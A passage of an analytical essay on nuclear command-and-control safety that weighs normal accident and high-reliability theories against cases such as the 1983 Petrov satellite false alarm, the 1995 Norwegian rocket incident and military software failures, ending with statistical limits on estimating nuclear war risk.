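Haavik concludes that the debate stalled at an early stage and has persisted "despite a lack of progress". Some critics he cites suspect that researchers refer to Perrow mainly to show they know the literature.

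### Reliability and safety

Leveson and colleagues argue that both sides have confused reliability with safety, though a system can have either without the other. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses.

Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its landing legs unfolded during descent and produced spurious signals, as expected. The software's designers had been told that such signals would mean the spacecraft had touched down, so the software shut off the engines while it was still in the air. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs, software and engines all worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash.

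The false alert at Moorestown in 1962 was similar, because the test tape and the radar both worked properly. Safety and reliability can also conflict. A chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while poisoning its neighbors, and not building it would be perfectly safe but produce nothing. In nuclear command, "always" is mainly a demand for reliability and "never" a demand for safety. Extra communication links make a launch order more likely to get through, including one based on a false warning. Heimann (1993), in an article on the Challenger disaster, also argued that a theory of reliable organizations has to cover two types of error, which in a launch decision are wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back.

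The distinction resolves part of the argument over redundancy, because each side was right about the systems it had in mind. The Berkeley group saw overlapping checks catch random slips, while Perrow was concerned with design errors, which backups do little to prevent.

It also weakens Perrow's argument that attempts to make complex systems safer only add complexity. Dulac and colleagues reply that he considered redundancy and little else. Engineers can also remove a hazard, loosen the coupling or fit connectors that cannot be plugged in the wrong way round. NORAD did something similar when it changed its test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings. Engineers do not need to foresee every cause of an accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. But a mistaken nuclear launch has no equivalent of a lifeboat, so safety there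 depends almost entirely on prevention.

Leveson and her coauthors are just as critical of high-reliability theory. La Porte and Consolini had written that people in high-reliability organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Dulac and colleagues argue that such an organization cannot be interactively complex in Perrow's sense, because his definition requires interactions that people cannot fully understand. They also argue that air traffic control is not tightly coupled, because its rules keep aircraft separated. If so, the safe record of these organizations supports Perrow's theory. By contrast, over 3,000 of the space shuttle's more than 4,000 most critical components had waivers that allowed it to fly with problems that engineers had not completely resolved.

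This objection is serious, but it depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A carrier's whole flight program has slack, because officers in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft, but a single landing has almost none. Rochlin and colleagues were describing work under "tight coupling and severe time pressure".

SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that keeps submarines from flooding, is the only organization that Leveson and colleagues found to have successfully put safety first. In 45 years no submarine was lost through a loss of hull integrity, an impressive record that high-reliability theorists can fairly claim. However, the program deals with a single hazard, and the Navy seldom has any reason to accept more risk of flooding in return for something else. Most organizations face harder choices. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers that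 counted down the seconds to a space station deadline, whatever its managers were saying about safety.

As an alternative, Leveson developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts write down constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, then work out who or what must enforce each one, what information the controller needs, and how the controller's picture of the system might differ from its actual state. The Mars lander's software, for example, registered that it had landed when it had not. In a study of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, the team's modeling suggested that trying to speed up development would shorten the schedule by less than 2 percent while greatly reducing safety.

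STAMP gives engineers more practical guidance than either of the older theories, but it is a method of analysis and does not predict how many accidents will remain after engineers use it. They still have to identify the right constraints, and leaders have to act on the results even when that is expensive. Sagan's political argument applies to STAMP as much as to the Berkeley group's findings.

### When designers never hear from users

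Ding (2024) objects in *Machine Failing* that researchers using either theory usually begin their account too late, after a military has put a system into service. Defense contractors write most military software, often by a "waterfall" method in which they fix the requirements first, then design, build and test the system. Its future operators can comment mainly at the end, when changes are expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affected safety came during the initial concept stage.

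He examines three accidents and one success. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. In the 1970s an engineer at RCA, the contractor, had argued unsuccessfully for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, operators in combat had to work out the change themselves from altitude readings taken at different times.

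Another possible cause looks much more like a normal accident. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A crew member asking about the old number would then have been told about an aircraft that really was descending. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen this and added an alert for changed numbers. The Navy's 153-page investigation report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

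The second case is the Patriot air defense system in the Iraq War of 2003. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, and locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired back. These three incidents were a quarter of the system's 12 engagements. The system had already had trouble telling friends from enemies in training exercises, and a Defense Department panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem. The F/A-18 case was less predictable. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, so in this case adding radars produced a false warning.

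In August 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen steering system had a backup mode that let crew in different parts of the ship take control, and they lost track of who was steering. The captain often used this mode because he did not understand some of the automated functions. High-reliability theorists value operators who can depart from procedure, but here doing so removed safeguards. The crew were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, conditions those theorists would expect before an accident. Crews the Navy later surveyed overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

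The success was the airlift from Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, the Air Force's software unit, had developed its planning tool in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The tool began to fail as the number of flights exceeded its capacity, and engineers worked with users to make several fixes within 12 hours. The military directed 2,627 flights in all.

Ding makes a good case that both theories are incomplete as applied to military software. His explanation also fits NORAD's ill-suited 427M computers. But he overstates how new the idea is. Perrow had already blamed poor design for much of what went wrong at Three Mile Island. According to Bourrier, the Berkeley group had planned from the start to ask whether new technology disrupts safe working habits, and La Porte refused to leave design questions to engineers.

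Four cases also cannot show how much the method of development matters. Ding does not count the waterfall systems that worked safely or the systems built in short cycles that failed, and his one success lasted 17 days. Mistakes in a planning tool are less dangerous than mistakes in a missile battery. Ding himself warns that continuous updating may not suit nuclear command and control, where the stakes are higher.

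### What evidence would separate the positions

A fair test of normal accident theory would compare individual systems instead of whole industries. Engineers who did not know the accident records would score each system for interactive complexity and coupling. Other investigators, who did not know the scores, would sort each system's later accidents by cause. If systems with high scores had no more accidents from unexpected combinations of failures than the rest, Perrow would be wrong about what makes systems dangerous.

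Researchers could test high-reliability theory by comparing organizations that run similar systems but differ in training, reporting and local authority. The sample would have to include mediocre organizations, which the Berkeley group left out. If those practices did not predict fewer serious incidents, that would count against the theory. If they did, researchers would still need to find out how few incidents the best organizations have when their systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's pessimism is justified only if that number stays well above zero, however good the organization is.

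Such studies are feasible only for fairly frequent events. Suppose that ten good organizations average two serious incidents a year each, and ten ordinary ones average four. After five years the totals would be about 100 and 200, a gap far too large to be chance. If each organization also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of the twenty had one in those five years.

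Ding's argument is easier to test, because the US military is moving Aegis and other major combat systems toward continuous development. Researchers could compare mishaps per hour of use before and after the change, although they would have to allow for differences in training and missions. To test STAMP, analysts could publish a list of hazards before a system enters service, and others could later check how many of its accidents involved hazards on the list.

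These tests are hardest to run on nuclear warning systems. Few countries have such systems, and they keep most of the records secret. Researchers with full access could count false alerts and measure how quickly officers dismissed them, but nearly all of them would come from times when nobody expected an attack.

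## What does the 1983 Soviet satellite false alarm show?

The best-known Soviet false alarm came at a more dangerous time than the American ones of 1979 and 1980. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and NATO was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false, and many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

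Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but a launch would have been unlikely even if he had chosen wrongly, because Soviet forces were organized to wait for nuclear explosions before firing. The incident is stronger evidence that a warning system can raise a false alarm while its equipment is working normally than that Petrov prevented a launch.

### How the satellites looked for missiles

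The satellites, called Oko ("eye"), carried infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of missiles rising from bases in the United States. The sensors could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains that the designers therefore had the satellites look sideways, past the edge of the Earth, so that a climbing missile would appear against dark space.

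Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day in an elongated orbit, at altitudes from about 600 to about 39,700 kilometers. It could see a missile against space only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile. That was true for about six hours a day, so constant coverage needed at least four satellites. The full design had nine, partly so that the loss of one would not leave a gap. More important, according to Podvig, several satellites watching the same area were less likely to be blinded at the same time by the sun or by reflections from clouds. The designers therefore knew that clouds could reflect sunlight into the sensors, but the extra satellites were meant to prevent a missed launch, and in 1983 the reflections caused a false alarm.

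Only seven of the system's first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 were lost this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military accepted the system for limited duty in 1978, when it usually had no more than two working satellites, and for full duty in 1982. Petrov recalled that superiors had told the staff to overlook its shortcomings because engineers would fix them later.

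### Sunlight over Montana

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) give the most detailed explanation of the alarm in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was nearing the top of its orbit. They calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have reached the sun just as the alarm sounded.

Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds acted like mirrors. The sideways view was supposed to suppress sunlight, because light traveling through a long stretch of air loses much of its infrared, but high clouds have less air above them to absorb it. As different clouds caught the sun, the computer reported one launch and then four more.

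Forden and his coauthors call this a guess, and it depends on clouds whose presence they could not confirm. The broader explanation has better support. A high-level commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, according to Podvig's 2025 study of Soviet nuclear operations. Podvig cites a 1993 memoir by Yuri Votintsev, a Soviet general.

### What Petrov saw and reported

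Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control station southwest of Moscow. He was an engineer who worked on the station's software and commanded a shift about twice a month to stay familiar with the system. The journalist David Hoffman interviewed him in 2006 for *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race. In a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig calls that book the best description of the incident.

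A siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "launch". The system rated the alert as highly reliable. Petrov ordered his crew to check the equipment and software, and they found no malfunction. But the satellites also sent a visible-light picture, and the specialists watching it saw no missile.

A full check would have taken ten minutes, so Petrov telephoned his superiors before it was finished and said the alarm was false. While he was still on the line, the system reported four more launches and changed its warning from a launch to a missile attack, but he kept to his judgment.

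Petrov gave several reasons over the years for judging the alert false. His training had taught him that a nuclear war would begin with a massive strike, and in an interview carried by the Sun Journal he said that anyone who attacked with five missiles "would have to be completely crazy". He also knew that the system was new and unreliable. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he added that the alert looked too good, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions.

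Petrov told the BBC that he had thought the odds were 50-50, but his argument about the number of missiles justified much more confidence that the alarm was false. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and that an attack had a 1 in 100 chance of looking like five missiles. Suppose the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such a false alarm on any given night. The chance that the alarm was real would then be about 1 in 1,000.

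If the computer had reported hundreds of missiles, as it probably would in a real attack, and false alarms of that size were just as common, the chance of a real attack would have risen to about 9 percent. Petrov's best argument therefore depended partly on luck, because the clouds determined how many launches the computer reported. It also assumed that the United States would not try to kill the Soviet leaders with a handful of missiles, a kind of attack those leaders feared.

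### Which parts of the story are reliable?

Documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are almost nonexistent, so historians depend on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. Petrov kept silent for ten years, and most of his interviews came decades after the event. They agree on the main points but differ on several details:

| Claim | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| **A serious false alarm came from the satellites in 1983** | Votintsev's memoir, a semi-official history and Petrov | Strong, although the history dates it to July |
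| **Petrov reported that it was false** | Petrov, in several interviews | Fairly strong; Podvig sees no reason to doubt him |
| **The visible-light picture showed no missiles** | Petrov's earlier interviews | Fairly strong |
| **Other satellites seemed to confirm the attack** | A 2016 interview | Weak |
| **Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors** | Some journalists' retellings | Very weak; he says he telephoned them |
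| **Another officer would have reported an attack** | Petrov's opinion | Weak |

The 2016 interview appears in GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). If it is right about the other satellites, the sunlight explanation is harder to accept, because a second satellite would have viewed the clouds from a different angle. But this version also dates Petrov's start at the station to 1983, whereas he told Hoffman he had arrived eleven years earlier. It is probably the least reliable of the main accounts. The BBC's article contradicts itself by stating that Petrov decided not to tell his superiors and later describing his call to army headquarters.

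### Was his decision decisive?

People who tell the popular version assume that a report of an attack would have led quickly to a Soviet launch. *Cuban Missile Crisis, a misplaced tape* (Meyer, 2022) quotes an American congressman who said that the Soviets "likely would have ordered a massive retaliatory strike" if Petrov had followed protocol. The BBC also describes retaliation as almost certain.

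Podvig disagrees, and his description of the chain of command makes the popular version hard to defend. Serpukhov-15 reported to the command post of the early-warning army. That post reported to the Air Defense Forces, which reported to the General Staff. Only the General Staff could begin the launch procedure, and it would have had to involve the political leadership.

Even then, the leaders could not simply order a launch, because in peacetime Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out the order. The leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the channels for transmitting a launch order. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still decide not to retaliate. A false alarm produces no explosions, so the procedure should have stopped at the waiting stage.

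The Soviet Union had practical reasons to wait. Its radars were on its own territory, so they would detect missiles too late to leave much time for a decision. It also expected to have enough forces left after a first strike to retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

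The radars provided another check, with up to about 15 minutes' warning, so radar operators should have seen real missiles roughly 15 minutes after the satellites did. Reflected sunlight could not have created the same false missiles on radar. The sun sometimes disturbed Soviet radars with radio noise, according to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list on GlobalSecurity.org, but noise looks very different from five incoming warheads.

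How far the alarm traveled is uncertain, but in neither of two accounts was Petrov the only safeguard against war. Podvig thinks the alarm probably went automatically all the way to the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment, so senior officers would have had it regardless of what Petrov did. According to the GlobalSecurity.org list, the alarm never became an official warning to the higher command posts, because the satellites were only one part of the system. That would mean another safeguard had already worked.

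Other officers had also doubted a machine. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces, and only one obeyed. But the three levels above Petrov would all have been looking at the same satellite data, so they would not have been independent checks.

The main argument on the other side is that Soviet leaders were afraid of an attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) include a 1981 speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Andropov was leading the country when the false alarm occurred in September 1983. Bruce Blair described the whole Soviet system as "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it" (quoted in the AI Incident Database).

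Podvig's judgment that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" is more convincing than Blair's account, although Podvig too relies on interviews and a few technical histories. Soviet leaders could technically have fired before any explosion, and fear might have made them more willing to believe the alarm. But Blair's description of the mood does not show that they would have abandoned a procedure designed to make them wait.

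A more plausible danger is that the General Staff and the leaders would have sent the preliminary command. That would not have started a war, but it would have removed the physical block on launching, leaving fewer steps between a second mistake and a launch.

### Did any part fail?

Normal accident theorists can point to a system that the military rushed into service, an alignment of sun, clouds and satellite that its software could not handle, and an officer who averted the danger by dismissing a high-confidence warning. Petrov's presence was partly luck. With two twelve-hour shifts a day, an officer who commands twice a month is on duty for about one shift in thirty. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that "they were lucky it was me on shift".

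High-reliability theorists can answer that Petrov, an engineer who knew the software, was in command because the station gave its analysts regular shifts as commander. This resembles the aircraft carriers' practice of having people learn several jobs. The organization had also provided the second source of information that Petrov compared with the alert, and had taught him what a real attack should look like. His doubts about the instrument are also the kind that Schulman found in reliable organizations.

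That account explains well why Petrov reached the right answer, but it fits the organization less well. According to the BBC, the rules required the duty officer to decide from the computer's output and treated the visual observers as a support service. Podvig writes that the satellites' designers took particular pride in leaving the assessment to computers. The station's rules gave little encouragement to the people there who could catch the error.

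Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety helps to explain the false alarm. The sensor correctly detected a bright infrared source, and the computer matched the signal to the pattern of a rocket flare. The alarm sounded, and the crew's checks found nothing broken. The high reliability rating measured how closely the signal fitted that pattern, and reflected sunlight could apparently fit it very well.

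Whether the software failed depends on its specification, which is not public. According to RFE/RL, the program was supposed to filter out reflections from clouds and did not. If so, a component failed to meet its specification. But if the specification never covered such strong reflections, every part may have worked as required, as on the Mars Polar Lander.

Either way, the useful safeguard was the visible-light picture, even though the rules gave it less weight.

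### The reprimand

According to RFE/RL, Petrov's superiors first praised him and, he said, promised him a reward. A few days after the alarm, he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. His superiors later reassigned him, and he retired early. Petrov believed that investigators wanted a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the system had gone into service with flaws.

Sagan's political theory predicts this kind of treatment, but the evidence for the motive is Petrov's belief. The semi-official history reports that the defense minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, so blame did not fall only on the junior officer. The commission also reportedly identified the software problem.

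The reprimand could still have discouraged learning, whatever its motive. Sailors on the aircraft carriers could halt a landing without fear of punishment, but an officer at Serpukhov-15 who heard what had happened to Petrov might reasonably decide to keep the log in order and pass on any warning from the computer. Officers would then be less likely to question the next false alarm.

Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. The false alarm may also have hurried the launch of a satellite stationed over the Atlantic from 1984, which viewed the missile fields from a second angle. Forden and his coauthors think the Soviet Union probably stationed it there to fix the problem, but the plan predated the alarm. According to Podvig's 2002 history, the Soviet Union had registered that orbital position in 1981 and planned to start using it in 1982.

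Earlier incidents also suggest that militaries learned unevenly from false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran the live warning computer in training mode during a visit by a senior party official, without telling his superiors. The warning of a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 another Soviet computer treated a test trajectory of an American missile as real. Eight months later, test data appeared on NORAD's live screens. Secrecy kept the Americans from learning from the two Soviet cases, but the Soviet military could have learned from the first before the second occurred.

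### Would a machine have launched?

People often conclude from this story that a machine in Petrov's place would have started a nuclear war. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near harm from AI systems, includes the alarm.

A computer made the first assessment and got it wrong, and a program that simply passed on its result would have reported an attack. But Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and a machine with only his job would have had none either. To conclude that automation would have led to war, one has to assume that the machine also replaced the General Staff and the political leaders, and that nobody required it to wait for explosions before launching.

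The inference also assumes that an automated system would have had less to go on than Petrov did. The Oko program looked for rocket flares. It did not assess whether five missiles made sense as a first strike, or whether a system less than a year into full service deserved much trust. Engineers could have added a rule that treated any apparent attack with fewer than, say, 50 missiles as doubtful, and it would have worked in 1983. But someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand, an enemy who learned of it could have exploited it, and it would have failed if sunlight reflecting off clouds had produced enough false detections. Petrov could combine several reasons for doubt that nobody had written into a procedure.

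If Petrov was right about his colleagues, most of them would have reported an attack, just as the imagined machine would. The incident therefore supports having someone who is able and willing to question the computer, and not every human operator would be.

The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises the separate concern that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. Petrov's crew had a similar problem with much simpler software. They could see that the computer had assigned the alarm high confidence, but could not find out why in the few minutes they had.

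### The Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closer to automating a launch with Perimeter, a backup system for sending launch orders. It used command missiles that could transmit an order directly to individual silos if an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, and some describe it as a machine that could retaliate by itself.

According to Podvig's 2025 study, the preliminary command would allow a reserve command post to issue a launch order only after it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. A false satellite alarm could not meet those conditions. Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who expect their forces to survive an attack and retaliate have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning.

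It also created a new risk. If leaders had sent the preliminary command because of a false alarm, and an accidental nuclear explosion had then coincided with a loss of communications, the reserve post might have concluded that the country was under attack. That combination is very unlikely, but it is the kind of interaction that concerned Perrow.

In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed a mode in which the reserve post might issue the launch order automatically once all the conditions were met. They would have activated this mode only in a dangerous period and would have warned the adversary that it was active. The documents Podvig cites indicate that the idea lacked enough support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch, but it is unknown how much freedom the officers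 at the reserve post had.

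## What do later catalogues of near misses add?

Petrov's false alarm became public in the 1990s, too late to be included in Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. Several writers have since compiled catalogues of near misses that extend the record to other countries and past the end of the Cold War, and that correct Sagan in places. But the catalogues overlap a good deal, and a list of incidents that ended safely can't establish how likely a nuclear war was.

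The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation published Alan Phillips's list of 20 mishaps in 1998. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) is a history of American nuclear weapons and their accidents. In a 2014 report for the British institute Chatham House, Lewis and colleagues examined 13 cases of near nuclear use. The Union of Concerned Scientists described a dozen incidents in 2015.

| | What it covers | Main evidence | Overlap with Sagan | Main additions |
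|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phillips** | False alerts, navigation errors, a bomber crash, risky alerts | Sagan's book wherever sources disagreed | At least 15 of 20 entries | The 1995 Norwegian rocket |
| **Schlosser** | Mainly accidents with US weapons | Interviews and official documents | Some bomber crashes and false alerts | Accounts from weapon designers |
| **Lewis and colleagues** | Near use through misjudgment, excluding weapon accidents | Declassified documents, testimony, interviews | 4 of 13 | Soviet, Israeli, Indian and Pakistani cases |
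| **Union of Concerned Scientists** | Crashes, false warnings, lost communications, failed inspections | Schlosser for five entries, Sagan for one | At least 3 of 12 | Four cases from 1995 to 2010 |

The compilers borrowed from one another, so an incident that appears in all four lists may not have been confirmed four times. The Union of Concerned Scientists, for example, cites Schlosser for the 1960 moonrise alarm. Details also differ between lists. Lewis and colleagues list three nuclear torpedoes on each of the Soviet submarines near Cuba, while other accounts list one.

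Two of the lists also include the case of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States. To warn of an imminent Soviet attack, he was to telephone twice, a minute apart, and only breathe into the receiver. The calls came in November 1962, after his arrest. Phillips dates them to 2 November, and Lewis and colleagues to 22 November. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, guessed that Penkovsky had been caught and did not alert London or Washington, although the rules required him to. Penkovsky's American handler did report the signal, and the CIA made further checks. Because both responses ended safely, it is hard to say that Cowell's disobedience prevented a disaster.

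The new evidence on Britain's bombers during the Cuban crisis is more useful. In Sagan's account, a commander raised their alert without his government's knowledge. Lewis and colleagues report that the rules allowed the head of Bomber Command to order that alert level himself, and they found no sign that he defied ministers. This makes the episode look less like a loss of control. They also cite crews who remembered sitting in their cockpits at five minutes' readiness on 27 October, a higher state than official accounts describe, which suggests that the official record is still incomplete.

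### What the new cases show

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs that NATO might use an exercise to hide a first strike. Moscow wrongly told the KGB's London office by cable that US bases had gone on alert, and Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their readiness. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer working for British intelligence, told the West about these fears. But General Andrian Danilevich of the Soviet General Staff said nobody there had believed an attack was imminent.

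Normal accident theorists can point out that one side's rehearsal fed the other side's warning effort, although both were precautions. High-reliability theorists can reply that some people saw the danger beforehand. According to Lewis and colleagues, American officials worried about how a realistic drill would look to Moscow and kept President Reagan out of it. How close the exercise came to causing war depends on what Soviet leaders believed, and their archives on that point remain closed.

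The best new evidence about redundancy comes from a peacetime accident in August 2007, when an Air Force crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that the crew had several opportunities to check for live warheads and that nobody followed the procedure. The bomber flew 1,500 miles to Louisiana, and for 36 hours nobody in the Air Force knew that the weapons were missing. Several checks failed together, as Sagan would have expected. But half of the Air Force's nuclear units had failed their safety and security inspections in 2003, despite advance notice. High-reliability theorists can fairly say that inspectors had already measured a decline in good practice, and their theory requires that decline to come before the accident.

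Schlosser's book also bears on whether leaders put safety first. Lewis and colleagues quote its account of a 1955 Army study, which set the acceptable yearly chance of an accidental explosion in the United States at 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb and 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb. The atomic bomb figure implies about a 33 percent chance of at least one such explosion in 50 years. Two years later another military office proposed a much stricter limit for hydrogen bombs, of less than 1 in 10 million over a weapon's ten-year life. The Army's figure for atomic bombs is hard to reconcile with putting safety first, though the later standard suggests that attitudes were changing.

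Some of the Chatham House cases have little bearing on either theory. One, from the 1973 war, concerned a political decision about deliberate use. According to an aide to a senior government adviser, Israel's defense minister, Moshe Dayan, proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. The 1999 conflict between India and Pakistan is more relevant, because Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said he had learned from President Clinton that Pakistan's army was moving nuclear warheads. If Sharif was telling the truth, civilian leaders outside the United States can also lose track of their forces.

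### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the aurora over Svalbard. It was much larger than the research rockets Norway had used before, and its first stage came from a retired American missile. It climbed about 930 miles.

Norway's foreign ministry had written to neighboring governments, including Russia's, on 21 December. The letter gave the launch site and the predicted landing zone, but because the launch depended on the weather, it gave a window from 15 January to 10 February instead of a date. Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, complained afterward that Norway had given no precise time. Lewis and colleagues reject the complaint and think the notice probably got lost before it reached the radar operators at Olenegorsk. That loss seems to have been the main failure,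 although even operators who had read the letter would have known only that a rocket might be launched on any of 27 days.

On radar, the rocket looked very much like a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. Petrov had reasoned in 1983 that nobody would start a war with five missiles, but Russian officers could see why an attacker might fire just one. A nuclear explosion high above Russia could disable the country's sensors with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack.

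Within minutes, officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin and brought him one of the three briefcases used to authorize a nuclear launch. Yeltsin spoke by phone with Kolesnikov, who had another briefcase, while they tracked the rocket. After several minutes it became clear that the rocket would come down outside Russia, near Spitsbergen. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that Russian satellites watching the American missile fields had seen no other launches.

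Accounts differ on how close Yeltsin came to launching. The Union of Concerned Scientists says he retrieved launch codes and prepared to retaliate, and Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched. Phillips considered such claims debatable. Opening the briefcase put Yeltsin in a position to decide, but it is not evidence of whether he was inclined to launch. If Russia still followed the Soviet practice of normally waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating, a launch was still several steps away.

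The barriers that held were mostly there by design. Radar tracked the rocket long enough to show where it would land, and a different kind of sensor showed no wider attack. High-reliability theorists can therefore count the outcome as a success. But the year was also calm, and Yeltsin had little reason to expect an American strike. During a confrontation, officers might have feared that they would lose the chance to respond if they waited a few more minutes.

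The cause fits normal accident theory well. The radar worked properly, the rocket flew as planned and Norway sent its notice, but a gap in communication let a scientific experiment alarm Russia's nuclear command. Much the same thing had happened in October 1962, when the Moorestown operators saw a test missile that nobody had told them about. American officers corrected that fault within a day. Thirty-two years later a similar fault caused an alarm that reached a head of state, so Russia's forces had evidently not learned from the American case.

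### Prudence or luck?

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais thinks the catalogues exaggerate. His *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) reviewed 37 episodes, 12 of them technical incidents, and placed them between "not-so-close" and "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. The historian Francis Gavin similarly writes in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban Missile Crisis.

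Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House study, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous, and that scholars and officials have failed to learn how limited that control was in past crises. The Chatham House study credits several safe outcomes to individuals who broke the rules.

The two sides often agree about what happened, for example that Petrov doubted his computer and that Arkhipov apparently calmed his captain. Tertrais can call this prudence, while Pelopidas can call it luck that these particular men were there. They disagree partly about whether other people in those positions would have done the same, which the historical record rarely shows. Cowell's case is unusual because two people received the same signal and chose differently.

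If Tertrais is right that prudence prevented disaster, this supports high-reliability theory only where organizations produced that prudence through selection, training or a second source of information. A cautious president can make up for a badly run warning center. If Pelopidas is right that luck prevented disaster, this supports Sagan's doubts about control but not necessarily Perrow's structural claim, because luck can save people from careless management as well as from unforeseeable combinations of failures.

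Tertrais's verdict is persuasive for many individual entries. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants missiles taken off high alert, says that only one or two things went wrong in most incidents and that many posed no serious risk in themselves. The verdict is less persuasive for the whole nuclear age, because nobody has a complete list of incidents. Lewis and colleagues warn that there may be many more cases than the known ones, and that the United States and Britain look worse than other countries partly because they release more documents. France does not appear among their 13 cases. According to the Nautilus Institute's *France*, a 2008 French law allows the government to keep documents about making and handling nuclear weapons secret forever.

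Undisclosed false alerts do not necessarily mean that the past was more dangerous than it looks, because each one that officers dismissed was also an error that somebody caught. Newly discovered incidents should raise the estimated risk mainly if they came closer to war than the known cases, or if they show that a trusted safeguard failed.

### What can 77 quiet years rule out?

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of an accidental nuclear war were the same every year, *p*, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years to 2026 would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. That chance falls below 5 percent only when *p* is above about 3.8 percent, so the absence of such a war rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only annual risks higher than that.

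The engineer Martin Hellman estimates the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war only to the nearest factor of ten, and considers 10 percent almost surely too high. The 77 years without an accidental war are evidence for that judgment, but they do little to show which lower figure is right. That many quiet years would be only about twice as likely if the yearly risk were 0.1 percent as they would be if it were 1 percent. It would take roughly 330 such years before the evidence favored the lower figure by 20 to 1.

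Counting near misses instead of years does not solve the problem. If 20 incidents each had a 5 percent chance of escalating to war, all 20 would still end safely about 36 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, 20 safe endings rule out only an average chance above about 14 percent. A list of 60 lowers that limit to about 5 percent, but with three times as many incidents, the limit on the yearly risk hardly changes. These calculations also treat all incidents as equally dangerous and independent of one another, but the 11 entries in Phillips's list that relate to the Cuban crisis plainly were not.

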